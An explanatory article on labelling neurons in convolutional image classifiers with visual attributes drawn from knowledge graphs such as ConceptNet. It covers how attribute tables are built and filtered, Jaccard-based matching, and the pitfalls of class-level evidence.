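# Matching neurons in image classifiers to visual attributes from knowledge graphs

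## What is being matched, and what a match claims

Neuron labelling is a family of methods for describing the inside of a trained image classifier. Researchers take one component of the network at a time, record its output over many images, and look for a readable property, such as "striped" or "has wheels", that goes with a high output. Some methods need images on which people have marked the properties by hand. Others take the properties from a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts about everyday things, and need only the class names that the classifier already has. The labels look alike in either case, but they can mean quite different things. A label like "striped" can be read as a weak claim that needs little evidence, or as a stronger claim that needs more.

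### From an image to one number per neuron

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Their input is an image, represented as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The first layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter that covers three by three pixels has 27 weights, nine for each colour. The network slides the filter over the image. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative result with zero. The results form a new grid, called an activation map or channel. *Summit* (2019), a paper on visualising such networks, gives the example of an edge-detecting filter, whose channel has larger values wherever the image has an edge.

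Filters in the second layer do the same to the stack of channels from the first, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and each later layer draws on a wider patch of the image. Pooling steps between layers shrink the channels by replacing each small block of values with its largest value or its average. Many networks end with fully connected layers, in which each unit outputs a single number computed from a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The final layer has one unit per class, and a function called softmax turns its numbers into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get a high probability. Each training image is labelled only with its class, and nobody assigns a filter to an attribute such as stripes, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each filter responds to.

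A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer or one unit of a fully connected layer. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call both "units" in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. All positions in a channel share one filter, so it makes sense to give the whole channel a single label, although some textbooks count each position as a separate neuron. A neuron's activation is its output for an image, which is one number in a fully connected layer and a grid of numbers in a convolutional layer.

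In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) altered three well-known classifiers so that the last convolutional layer of each had 1,024 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 values. They expected each unit to respond to some visual pattern within its patch of the image, which would make the channel a map of where that pattern is. Neuron labelling starts from the same expectation, which may be wrong for a given neuron.

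An attribute such as "striped" usually describes a whole image or a whole class, so the grid must be reduced to one number. The usual choices are the mean and the maximum, which can rank images in opposite order. Suppose a neuron responds to stripes and its channel has 14 by 14, or 196, positions. A photograph of a man in a small striped tie activates it at 9.8 in one position and zero elsewhere. A photograph of a zebra that fills half the frame activates it at 2 in 98 positions and zero elsewhere. The maximum ranks the tie first, 9.8 to 2, but the mean ranks the zebra first, 1 to 0.05.

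Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, describe the maximum as the peak strength of a feature and the mean as its amount, and they warn that small but strongly activating samples can compromise the maximum. *Summit* uses the maximum because averaging may dampen the channels that matter. The better choice probably depends on the attribute. According to *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), the mean is better for low-level properties, which spread over the whole map, and the maximum is better for objects, which usually occur in one place. By that reasoning, a search for colours and textures should use the mean, a search for wheels or horns should use the maximum, and a method that uses one summary for every attribute will match some of them less well.

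Neurons also differ in scale. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that one neuron's activations may range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, so a fixed cut-off for "active" would mean something different for each. A common remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each neuron, for instance by counting it as active only on the few percent of images that activate it most.

### Knowledge graphs and the attributes in them

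*Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data about the real world whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. An edge and the two nodes it joins form a triple of subject, relation and object. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes ConceptNet, a free graph of common-sense facts that has gaps and errors. The triples below use ConceptNet's notation. The facts about wheels and driving are examples from that paper, and the rest are illustrations in the same form.

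| Triple | Use as a visual attribute |
|---|---|
| (zebra, HasProperty, striped) | "striped", a pattern |
| (zebra, HasA, mane) | "has a mane", a part |
| (zebra, IsA, animal) | none: a category, with no one look |
| (wheel, PartOf, car) | "has wheels", once someone turns the triple round |
| (car, MadeOf, metal) | "metal", a material |
| (car, UsedFor, driving) | none: a purpose |

An attribute is a visual property that a triple assigns to a class. These triples form a class-attribute table, with classes as rows, attributes as columns and a mark for each triple. A mark describes the class in general, so a close-up of a zebra's muzzle counts as an image of something striped even if it shows no stripes. A blank is harder to interpret because, as Hogan and colleagues note, a graph represents incomplete information by omitting the edge. A blank between "skunk" and "striped" may mean only that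 nobody entered the fact.

People accept this because labelling every image separately takes far more work. Animals with Attributes, a dataset for testing whether a classifier can recognise classes it has no training pictures of, has 30,475 images of 50 animals and 85 attributes, according to *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018). Its attributes are labelled by class, which takes 50 × 85 = 4,250 judgements. Judging every image separately would take about 2.6 million. The 2018 dataset is a compromise, with attribute labels on 20 random images per class. Even labelling by class takes work when the classes are unfamiliar. Mall, Hariharan and Bala (2021), in *Field-Guide-Inspired Zero-Shot Learning*, call it tedious and expensive to annotate the full set of attributes for a new category, especially in fields that need experts.

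Class labels, by contrast, are already available, because the classifier needed them for training. If the graph lists the attributes of classes such as zebras and cars, a researcher can build an attribute table by looking up the class names, without anyone annotating images for attributes. However, the table contains no information about a particular image beyond its class.

### Scoring an overlap

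With the table in hand, both sides of a possible match are sets of classes: the classes for which the neuron is active and the classes that have the attribute. The Jaccard index measures how far two sets coincide. It is the number of members they share divided by the number of members in either:

A (neuron active) = {zebra, tiger, bee, lion}; B (striped) = {zebra, tiger, bee, skunk, clownfish}

J(A, B) = 3 shared classes / 6 classes in all = 0.5

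Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. A match is a pair whose score passes a threshold, and the attribute then becomes the neuron's label. The researcher chooses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, this neuron is labeled "striped", but with a threshold of 0.6 it has no label.

The index also works on sets of images, and on sets of pixels, where people who have datasets with outlined regions call it intersection over union. Its advantage over simpler scores shows in a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings on which the attribute is present, and recall is the share of the attribute's appearances on which the neuron fires. (Oikarinen and colleagues attach the two names the other way round, because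 they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

| Candidate label | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and recall gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score, so only the Jaccard index puts "pet" first on its own. Its drawback is that every value must first be converted to a yes or a no. Oikarinen and colleagues tested different scores on neurons whose correct label they knew, such as those of a final layer. Correlation with the raw activations picked out the correct labels better than the Jaccard index did, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. They think the likely reason is that the cut-off discards information.

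### Three claims behind the label "striped"

Suppose such a search labels a neuron in a late convolutional layer "striped". The label may mean that the neuron is active for classes that have stripes (the class claim), that it responds to stripes themselves, wherever they appear (the response claim), or that the network relies on that response when it picks a class (the use claim). Writers easily shift from one claim to another because all three use the same label.

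The class claim requires the least data, since no image needs an attribute label. A researcher runs the classifier's own images through it, finds the classes for which the neuron is active, and computes their overlap with the "striped" column of the table. This overlap depends on the table as well as the neuron, so it can be high for reasons unrelated to stripes. If a small classifier has only the classes zebra, tiger, goldfish, car and fire engine, then "striped" and "four-legged" mark exactly the same classes, and every neuron gets the same score for both. With more classes, the two columns are more likely to differ. Testing more attributes also means more comparisons. With 1,024 neurons and 85 attributes there are 87,040 pairs, some of which will overlap by chance, so a score means little until it is compared with scores from shuffled columns.

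Context can mislead in the same way even when the columns differ. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) finds that, among the components that matter for the class "ox" in one network, some respond to physical attributes such as horns and others to work such as ploughing. A neuron that detects ploughing scenes would be active for oxen, and if the graph lists horns but not ploughs, the neuron could only be labelled "horns". The "striped" neuron might likewise detect dry grass.

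To test the response claim, the researcher needs images of stripes without striped animals, such as striped shirts and awnings, and images of similar scenes without stripes, such as plain horses standing in the same grass as the zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced a method called TCAV for testing concepts in a network, similarly compares photographs of striped objects with random photographs. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) does this for single neurons, comparing each one's activation on images of its label with its activation on other images. The test images should also be new, because a label chosen to fit one collection will score well on that collection. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on separate data for finding a label and for evaluating it.

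If the neuron fires only on black and white stripes and not on tigers, "striped" is too broad a label and recall is low. If it fires on stripes and also on bookshelves, precision is low, and the neuron may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on units of AlexNet, one of the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues altered, and found that precision gave misleadingly high estimates. The most selective units missed many images of their object, fired on many images without it, or both. The study looked at objects and not at textures or colours, so its findings may not hold for "striped", but they are a good reason to check recall and false alarms as well as precision.

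Even a neuron that passes all this may play no part in the decision. The response claim concerns what goes into the neuron, and the use claim concerns what comes out of it. The difference is easiest to see in the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, where nothing but averaging and one layer of weights stands between the last channels and the classes:

score of class c = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

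F is a neuron's activation summarised over the map, and w is the weight that connects that neuron to class c. If the "striped" neuron has F = 4 on some photograph and a weight of 0.5 for zebra, it adds 2 to the zebra score. With a weight of 0 for horse, this multiplies the odds of zebra against horse by e² ≈ 7.4 after the softmax. With a weight of 0.5 for horse as well, both scores rise by 2 and the odds do not change, so the neuron does not help tell zebras from horses even though it responds to stripes.

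Neurons in earlier layers have no single weight connecting them to a class, so the evidence has to come from an intervention. The standard one is ablation, which means setting the neuron's output to zero, running the images again and seeing which predictions change. If the use claim is right, predictions for striped classes should get worse by more than predictions for plain ones, and by more than they do when another neuron is ablated. A drop for zebras would not be enough on its own, because ablating a dry-grass neuron could cause the same drop, so the use claim also needs the evidence for the response claim.

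There is evidence that networks use stripes in some form. *FastCAV* (2025), which applies a faster version of TCAV, found that "striped" influenced the class zebra, and that of four colours "red" mattered most for ladybug and fire engine. However, TCAV tests a direction in the activations of a whole layer, to which many neurons can contribute, so the finding does not show that any one neuron labelled "striped" influences the class zebra. Conversely, a network could depend heavily on stripes even if removing one "striped" neuron changed none of its predictions, because many other neurons may also be related to stripes. The SemanticLens paper counts over a hundred neurons related to dogs in one layer of a single ResNet, a common type of classifier.

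## Building the table of classes and attributes

To build a class-attribute table, a researcher links each class name to an entry in a knowledge graph and chooses which relations to read. The researcher then drops attributes that a photograph cannot show, merges different wordings of the same attribute, and sets a minimum weight for the remaining triples. Each step can add false marks to the table or remove true ones, and both errors affect later scores. The choice of graph comes first, because graphs differ in the facts they hold and in how they treat words with several meanings.

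### ConceptNet, WebChild and WordNet

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from volunteers. For version 5.5, Speer and colleagues combined these with facts from online games, Wiktionary, WordNet, a Japanese dictionary, part of an older logic-based collection called Cyc, and Wikipedia's infoboxes. This version has over 21 million edges and over 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English. Most of the edges don't help with visual attributes. Wiktionary supplies 18.1 million of them and most of the multilingual vocabulary. Statements such as "a wheel is part of a car" come from the volunteers and the games, whose edges are among the remaining three million or so. The graph is also sparse, with an average of 2.78 edges per node in version 5.6, counting every relation, according to *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*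 (2021).

Programs extract WebChild's facts from web text. *WebChild 2.0* (Tandon, de Melo and Weikum, 2017) describes the procedure, which starts from known facts, many of them from ConceptNet, and searches a large collection of short word sequences for places where both words of a fact occur. The phrase "that apple is red" yields the pattern "x is y", which the procedure then uses to find new facts such as "the sun is bright". A pattern that fits many unrelated relations, such as "x and y", gets a low score. A further step sorts the properties into 19 relations, including hasShape, hasSize, hasTaste and evokesEmotion. It also links each word to one dictionary sense, to distinguish a green plant in a garden from an industrial plant with a green policy.

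Such sorting helps in building a table of visible attributes, since a researcher can take colours and shapes and leave out tastes and emotions. On its *WebChild* page, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics reports an accuracy of more than 80 percent for over four million assertions. That figure covers all 19 relations together, so the accuracy for colours and shapes may be higher or lower. Version 2.0 has over 18 million assertions, but it also covers comparisons, parts and human activities. ConceptNet has nevertheless given more promising results than WebChild for matching neurons.

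WordNet is a dictionary-like database that has a separate entry for each sense of a word and connects the entries mainly by "is a" and "part of" links. It gives a banana's colour and shape only in the definition, which wordnet.dk's *banana* page quotes as "elongated crescent-shaped yellow fruit with soft sweet flesh", so a program that reads only the links finds neither. The fruit's "part of" link doesn't help either, because in ConceptNet's *en banana (n, food)* entry, imported from WordNet, it connects the fruit to the banana plant, not to the peel.

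### Linking class names to nodes

The simplest way to link a class to a node in the knowledge graph is by its exact name. *Wider Vision* (Liu, Delany and McKeever, 2021) did this for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers train most of these classifiers. Exact names fail when one word means two things. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and both match the same plain node in ConceptNet. ConceptNet lists that node as a type of wading bird and a type of lifting device, and as capable of lifting bricks. Speer and colleagues chose ambiguous nodes deliberately, because natural language is also ambiguous and facts are easier to extract that way.

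ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so each class has an exact sense, and ConceptNet has separate nodes for some senses. However, ConceptNet's *en crane (n, animal)* node holds only translations, one subtype (the whooping crane), one broader type (wading bird) and a link back to WordNet, with nothing about long legs or feathers. A researcher therefore has to choose between a single-sense node with almost no attributes and a fuller node that mixes two senses. A reasonable compromise is to sort the fuller node's triples by hand, which is feasible if only a small share of the thousand class names are ambiguous.

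Spelling causes gaps as well. Since version 5.5, ConceptNet has given each inflected word its own node, with a FormOf link to the root word. A search for "banana" alone therefore misses what volunteers wrote about "bananas". Including the plural adds links to "peel" and "bunch", but also to "crazy" and "insane". Synonyms cause similar gaps, so a search for "laptop" misses a fact about "a laptop computer".

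Rare names have few useful triples. According to Speer and colleagues, specific relations tend to connect common words, while rarer words have general links such as Synonym and RelatedTo. This affects ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred dog breeds. The usual remedy is inheritance along the IsA links, so that a crane gets "has wings" from "bird". Tandon and colleagues use WordNet's hierarchy in this way for their part-whole facts. But inheritance can add false attributes. The Mexican hairless, another ImageNet class, inherits fur from "dog". Breeds that inherit all their attributes also end up with identical rows, so no attribute in the table can describe a neuron that distinguishes between them.

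### Choosing relations and dropping what cannot be seen

ConceptNet's *Relations* page defines 34 relations, each with an example. Five of them are useful here.

| Relation | Example on the page | Use in the table | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasProperty | ice → cold | colours, patterns, textures | temperatures, tastes, opinions |
| HasA | bird → wing; pen → ink | parts | possessions, contents |
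| PartOf | gearshift → car | parts, after reversal | hidden parts |
| MadeOf | bottle → plastic | materials | materials under paint or cloth |
| IsA | car → vehicle | inheritance from broader classes | comparisons, loose phrases |

The page's own examples include the cold of ice, the ink in a pen and the gearshift of a car, which photographs seldom show. HasA is the least tidy of the five relations because its definition covers both inherent parts and possessions. ConceptNet's HasA triples include one in which many people have "poor taste in furniture", and its IsA triples include one in which a laptop computer is "larger than a PDA". Newer graphs have the same problem. Ascent++, built automatically from web pages (Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents*), includes *banana HasA many health benefits*.

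How many relations to keep depends on the purpose. *FVQA* (2016), a set of questions about images that require outside facts, keeps 11 from ConceptNet and adds comparisons from WebChild, such as a motorcycle being smaller than a car. Comparisons make poor columns because the value for a motorcycle depends on what it is compared with. Liu and colleagues kept only IsA and HasA. Their HasA graph had 13,774 edges and 1,263 nodes, fewer than the IsA graph. They still name non-visual triples as the main limitation of their work, and add that it is hard to tell whether some triples are visual. Their selection also loses most colours and materials, which ConceptNet lists under HasProperty and MadeOf.

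The triples therefore need to be filtered by visibility as well as by relation. For parts, Tandon and colleagues automate this by checking facts extracted from text against images, because text alone overrepresents unusual facts and object detectors alone make too many mistakes. A person can also remove attributes such as "refreshing" or "good to eat" by hand, once for all classes, since the list of attributes is much shorter than the list of triples.

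Neither method determines whether an attribute is visible in a particular photograph, and a class-attribute table cannot record this. *VCD* (2024), a dataset of common-sense facts about individual images, records it by splitting the HasProperty relation into one for properties currently observable in the image and one for those that are not.

### Merging wordings and setting a weight

Volunteers and web pages phrase the same attribute in many ways. A browser of common-sense statements from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists ten wordings for the zebra's stripes, including "have stripes", "is stripes", "be with stripes" and "have black stripes", with similarity scores between 0.95 and 1. Unless they are merged, each wording gets its own column in the table. Suppose a neuron fires for exactly ten striped classes, and the table has "stripes" for five of them and "striped" for the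 other five. The neuron's Jaccard index is 5/10 = 0.5 with each wording, but 1 when the two columns are merged.

Merging can also combine attributes that should stay separate. In the same browser, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *yellow* page gives a similarity of 0.82 between "be defined as color of banana" and "be defined as color of grass", so a cut-off of 0.8 would turn yellow and green into one attribute. A cut-off of 0.95 avoids this but still merges white stripes with black stripes.

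Rare attributes are usually removed at this stage. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025), a comparison of visual and linguistic representations of everyday objects, groups highly similar attributes and discards those that appear with fewer than five concepts, leaving 278 attributes. Rare attributes cause a particular problem in neuron labelling. If the zebra is the only class in the table with a certain attribute, any neuron that fires only for zebras scores a perfect 1 with that attribute, whatever it responds to in the picture.

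A researcher can filter the remaining triples by requiring a minimum weight. Speer explained in a 2016 mailing-list thread, *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, that an assertion's weight is the sum over all the sources that support it, and that the developers set the value for each source ad hoc. In ConceptNet, the statement that leather is a material has a weight of 4.9 from seven contributors, while most of the statements beside it have a weight of 1.0. A threshold just above 1 would remove the statement about poor taste in furniture, but it would also remove a useful visual fact, that petrels have narrow wings, which has a weight of 1.0. The weight mainly reflects how many people entered a fact, so a high threshold favours popular subjects and doesn't remove true, popular statements about things that can't be seen.

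### Five ImageNet classes before and after filtering

A few triples for each of five ImageNet classes show how much the filters remove. The zebra triples come from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics browser, which turns relations into phrases such as "be at africa", so the relation names given for them here are probably the original ones. The example uses no minimum weight, and a person sorted the triples for the two crane classes.

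| Class | Triple | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | HasA stripe | keep as "striped" |
| zebra | HasA black and white stripe | merge into "striped" |
| zebra | HasA eye, HasA nose | keep both |
| zebra | AtLocation Africa | drop: a place |
| zebra | CapableOf cross a river by swimming | drop: an ability |
| banana | (yellow, DefinedAs, color of banana) | add "yellow" by hand |
| crane (bird) | IsA bird | inherit "wings" from (bird, HasA, wing) |
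| crane (machine) | IsA lifting device | drop: a category |
| crane (machine) | CapableOf lift bricks | drop: an ability |
| laptop | IsA larger than a PDA | drop: a comparison |

The banana's colour needs a person's help because this triple is about yellow. It ends in the phrase "color of banana", which is a different node from "banana", so a search of the banana's own triples cannot reach it. After these decisions the table looks like this:

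| Class | striped | eyes | nose | wings | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| banana | | | | | ✓ |
| crane (bird) | | | | ✓ | |
| crane (machine) | | | | | |
| laptop | | | | | |

Fuller lists of triples would fill more cells, but the table already has several problems. The columns for stripes, eyes and nose are identical, so a neuron gets the same score for all three. The bird has no mark for eyes, so a neuron that responds to eyes and fires for both the zebra and the bird scores only 1/2 with the correct label. If both cranes had kept the shared node, the table would mark the machine as having wings, and the score of a neuron that responds to wings would drop from 1 to 1/2. Requiring at least five classes per attribute would delete every column, so that rule only makes sense for a table with many classes.

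### How faults in the table affect a match

Missing triples limit the score of a neuron that correctly detects an attribute. Suppose stripes are typical of ten classes and the graph records them for six. A neuron that fires for exactly the ten striped classes gets a Jaccard index of 6/10 = 0.6. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.6 because the four unrecorded classes count as false positives. A neuron that fires for exactly the six recorded classes gets 1. If those six are animals and the other four are objects such as awnings and deckchairs, a neuron for striped animals will score higher than a neuron for stripes.

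The gaps are unlikely to be random. Tandon and colleagues point out that people rarely state the obvious and report uncommon facts disproportionately. *Seeing What Tastes Good* gives the example of attribute lists written for research, in which people listed teeth for tigers but not for cats. Some kinds of attribute also appear in text more often than others. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) counted noun-attribute pairs in Wikipedia and found 331,480 for colour, 307,879 for material and 195,921 for shape. A graph built from such text will probably have fewer entries in the shape columns, so neurons that respond to shapes will more often get no label or a wrong one.

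Some systems treat a blank as a "no". Tiwari and Nadimpalli (2020), in *Learning semantic Image attributes using Image recognition and knowledge graph embeddings*, count every triple outside their small hand-made graph as false, and they list this assumption among their limitations. Counting a blank as unknown, and scoring a neuron only on classes with a known answer, works badly when the graph records almost only positive facts. A neuron that fires for the six recorded striped classes and for 300 classes with blanks would then score 1, because no known negative counts against it. ConceptNet has a relation for negatives, NotHasProperty, so a three-valued table is possible in principle, but it needs many more negatives than people normally write down.

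Attributes that are true of a class but not visible in most of its images can cause neurons to be mislabeled. Cars, minibuses and lorries all have gearshifts, but few photographs of them show one. A neuron that responds to gearshifts therefore stays inactive on most images of these classes and probably gets no match. A neuron that responds to wheels fires for all three classes and may well be labeled "has a gearshift", especially if the graph doesn't list wheels for one or two of them.

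Colour is hard to put into a yes-or-no table because it varies within a class. The browser of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics includes a food that ConceptNet describes as "red yellow or golden in color". If the table marks all three colours, every image of that food counts as red, yellow and golden. Recording the share of each colour would be more accurate. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) describes two collections that include such shares. The Color Dataset gives human-annotated distributions over 11 colours for 521 objects, and the Visual Commonsense Tests cover 2,877 objects for colour, 1,423 for material and 706 for shape. With such data, a researcher can mark a colour only where it applies to at least half of the class, or keep the shares and use correlation instead of the Jaccard index.

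### Attribute lists written by language models

Instead of using a graph, a researcher can ask a language model which visible attributes each class has. This avoids several of the steps above, since the prompt can specify whether a class name means the bird or the machine, ask only for what a photograph shows, and supply a fixed vocabulary. It also fills in the table's missing entries, because the researcher can ask about every pair of class and attribute. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a vocabulary of 278 attributes, this takes 278,000 yes-or-no questions, which is practical for a model but hardly for people.

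A language model's answers can still be wrong, and they lack the record of sources and contributors that comes with a ConceptNet triple. Language models also learn from text in which people leave out obvious facts. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* tested BERT, an early language model, and Oscar, a model trained on both text and images. Their answers matched the reference data least well for objects that appear less often in text and in image annotations. Current models are far more capable, so the size of those errors is a poor guide to theirs. But they may still do worse on less common objects, which would affect the same rare classes for which ConceptNet has few triples.

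The two collections of colours, shapes and materials can be used to measure a model's errors on the objects they cover. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* uses them to test how well methods rank candidate values, such as the 11 colours for one object. But ranking colours is easier than writing a complete list, and a good result would not show whether parts such as a cat's teeth are missing. Checking a sample of cells from the finished table by hand is a more direct test.

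Such a check has to count false marks separately, because even a low error rate can leave a rare attribute with more false marks than true ones. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 classes are striped and the model answers 5 percent of the questions wrongly in both directions. It marks 19 of the 20 striped classes as striped, but also 49 of the 980 others. A neuron that fires for exactly the 20 striped classes then shares 19 classes with the column, out of 69 in the two sets combined, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.28. A graph that recorded only six of the striped classes, with no false marks, would give the same neuron a slightly higher index of 0.3.

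## Matching through the classes a neuron responds to

A researcher can use a class-attribute table to label a neuron with the attribute whose classes best match the classes that activate the neuron. In 2022 Youmna Ismaeil and five colleagues published a framework that maps the hidden neurons of a convolutional network to class attributes from a commonsense knowledge graph. They wanted to avoid the large amounts of labelled data that most earlier methods need. Ismaeil's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Harnessing Knowledge Graphs for Explainable AI*, also begins with this framework.

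Ismaeil and colleagues evaluated the framework on two tasks. One uses copy-paste adversarial images, which are photographs with a piece of another photograph pasted in to cause a misclassification. The other is generalized zero-shot learning, in which a system has to recognise both classes from its training and classes it has never seen. They report in their summary that the framework is effective on both tasks, but they give no scores there. The steps and thresholds below are for a generic version of class-level matching, not their framework.

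### Class names as labels

The simplest related approach uses class names as labels instead of attributes. Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2020) call their version FilTag in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*. They scale the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1 and take the mean of each channel for each image. Then they average these means over all images of a class, which gives each filter one number per class. For each class and layer, they add the class name as a tag to the filters with the highest numbers, selecting either a fixed number of filters, k, or a fixed share, q.

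They applied this to VGG16, a widely used classifier, using 80 percent of the ImageNet photographs to assign tags and the rest for testing. With k = 1, one filter in the last convolutional layer got the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", and they concluded that it detects a yellow and black pattern. Another got "table lamp", "lampshade" and "yurt", which suggested that it detects a trapezoid. A third got three breeds of dog, and a fourth got only "cannon".

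In these cases a person inferred a visible property from the class names. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their tags do not describe ears, wings or legs, and they suggest using ConceptNet to find what the tagged classes have in common. As a first step, they linked the tags to ConceptNet, which yielded broader terms such as "dog". They also reviewed 100 filters by hand and found 88 percent agreement with common tags. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because people can find a common property in almost any three things. A reviewer might decide, for example, that a toucan, a table lamp and a cannon share a curved outline. Mixing in random groups of class names, without telling the reviewer which were random, would have shown how often this happens.

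On the test images, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the correct class was among the most frequent tags of the filters that an image activated. With q at 25 percent, it was among the top 50 tags in 80 percent of cases. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would put it there about 5 percent of the time, so new images of a class activate many of the same filters as earlier ones. But this doesn't test whether the "goldfinch" filter responds to yellow and black. A single filter's tags also aren't very informative at this setting, because if every class tags a quarter of the filters, the average filter carries 250 class names. Nguyen and colleagues note that larger values of q make the tags harder to interpret.

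FilTag also chooses filters for each class rather than classes for each filter, which favours filters with large outputs. Suppose one filter averages 0.5 for every class, while another averages 0.4 for zebras and zero for everything else. With k = 1, FilTag tags the first filter with every class name, including "zebra", and gives the second no tag. To find out what a neuron responds to, it is better to rank the classes by that neuron's averages and keep those above a cut-off.

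### Ten classes and four attributes

In an invented example, a classifier has ten classes: zebra, tiger, bee, pig, lion, fire engine, strawberry, lemon, polar bear and crow. One of its neurons is active for zebra, tiger and bee. The table has a column for each of four attributes, and the Jaccard index compares the neuron's three classes with each column.

| Attribute | Classes with a mark | Shared classes | Classes in either set | Jaccard index |
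|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | zebra, tiger, bee | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| partly black | zebra, tiger, bee, crow | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| has legs | zebra, tiger, bee, pig, lion, polar bear, crow | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| yellow | bee, lemon | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both "striped" and "partly black" are matches. If each neuron gets only its best attribute, the label is "striped".

Changing just one of the table's 16 marks can change the best label. If the graph had no triple for the bee's stripes, the "striped" column would contain only zebra and tiger. Its score would fall to 2/3, and "partly black" would become the best label with 3/4, even though the neuron and the images were the same.

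The cut-off for the neuron matters as much. Suppose its average activation is 2.1 for zebras, 1.8 for tigers, 1.5 for bees, 0.4 for crows, 0.3 for pigs and lower for everything else. Always taking the top five classes would include crows and pigs. "Partly black" would then score 4/5 = 0.8, "has legs" 5/7 = 0.71 and "striped" only 3/5 = 0.6. A cut-off at half the neuron's highest average, or 1.05, would select only the original three classes. But that rule can also fail, for instance if the bees are so small in their photographs that their average falls below 1.05. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search with several cut-offs and keep only the labels found every time.

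### Attributes shared by the same classes

Class-level matching cannot distinguish attributes that belong to the same classes. With the crow removed from the classifier, "striped" and "partly black" mark the same three classes, so both score 1 and no cut-off can separate them. Precision, recall and correlation cannot separate them either, because the two attributes have identical columns in the table, and any formula that compares the neuron with a column gives the same result for both. The neuron may respond to stripes, to black areas, or to the edges between dark and light fur.

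Such ties also occur in real data. Ozeki and Okatani, in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes*, matched single units to the 85 attributes of the 50 animals in Animals with Attributes. People assigned these attributes to the animals by hand, so gaps in a knowledge graph do not affect the result. The network had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its last hidden layer had 4,096 units. For each attribute, they plotted how strongly a unit responded to images of animals with the attribute and to images of animals without it. They then measured the overlap of the two distributions, which is 0 when they are completely separate and 1 when they are identical, and kept the unit with the smallest overlap. This measure uses every image's response and needs no cut-off, although each image still inherits its attributes from its class.

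| Attribute | Overlap for the best unit |
|---|---|
| skimmer | 0.145 |
| plankton | 0.145 |
| hands | 0.286 |
| stripes | 0.363 |
| swims | 0.366 |
| water | 0.366 |
| spots | 0.742 |
| smart | 0.752 |
| black | 0.774 |

"Swims" and "water" have the same score, probably because the same animals have both. The two best results, "skimmer" and "plankton", describe how animals feed. Ozeki and Okatani point out that the table gives these attributes only to animals that live in water, such as whales, so a unit could predict them by detecting blue or ocean. "Hands" belongs only to primates in this table, and the images that most activated its unit suggest that it detects primates and probably not hands.

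They are more confident in "stripes". The images that most activated its unit showed zebras, raccoons, tigers and skunks, which seemed to have no other visual property in common. The variety of animals makes this label more convincing than "hands", for which all the animals are closely related. Still, all four have black markings, as in the invented example. The table's "black" column couldn't have shown whether the unit was responding to stripes or black markings, because it records whether some members of a class are black. Sheep are marked as black, so even a photograph of a white sheep counts as black. Ozeki and Okatani think this may be why "black" has the worst score of all. For "blue", the table omitted an attribute that the photographs showed. The unit responded to photographs of killer whales, apparently because the photographs are blue, but the table doesn't list killer whales as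 blue, so the responses counted as errors.

Adding classes helps only if the new classes have one of the tied attributes without the other, such as crows, which are black but not striped, or red and white candy canes, which are striped but not black. Fifty more dog breeds would leave the two columns as similar as before. Several classes of each kind are better than one, since a neuron may stay inactive for crows for a reason unrelated to stripes, such as their small size in the photographs. The main difficulty is that attributes occur together. For example, animals with fur usually also have four legs, a tail and paws. The number of classes matters less, since ten classes already allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different columns.

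A researcher can find most ties before looking at any neuron by computing the Jaccard index between every two columns. For 278 attributes there are 38,503 pairs, which a computer can compare in moments. Attributes with identical or nearly identical columns can share one label, such as "striped or partly black". This doesn't resolve the tie, but it keeps the researcher from reporting an arbitrary choice as a finding.

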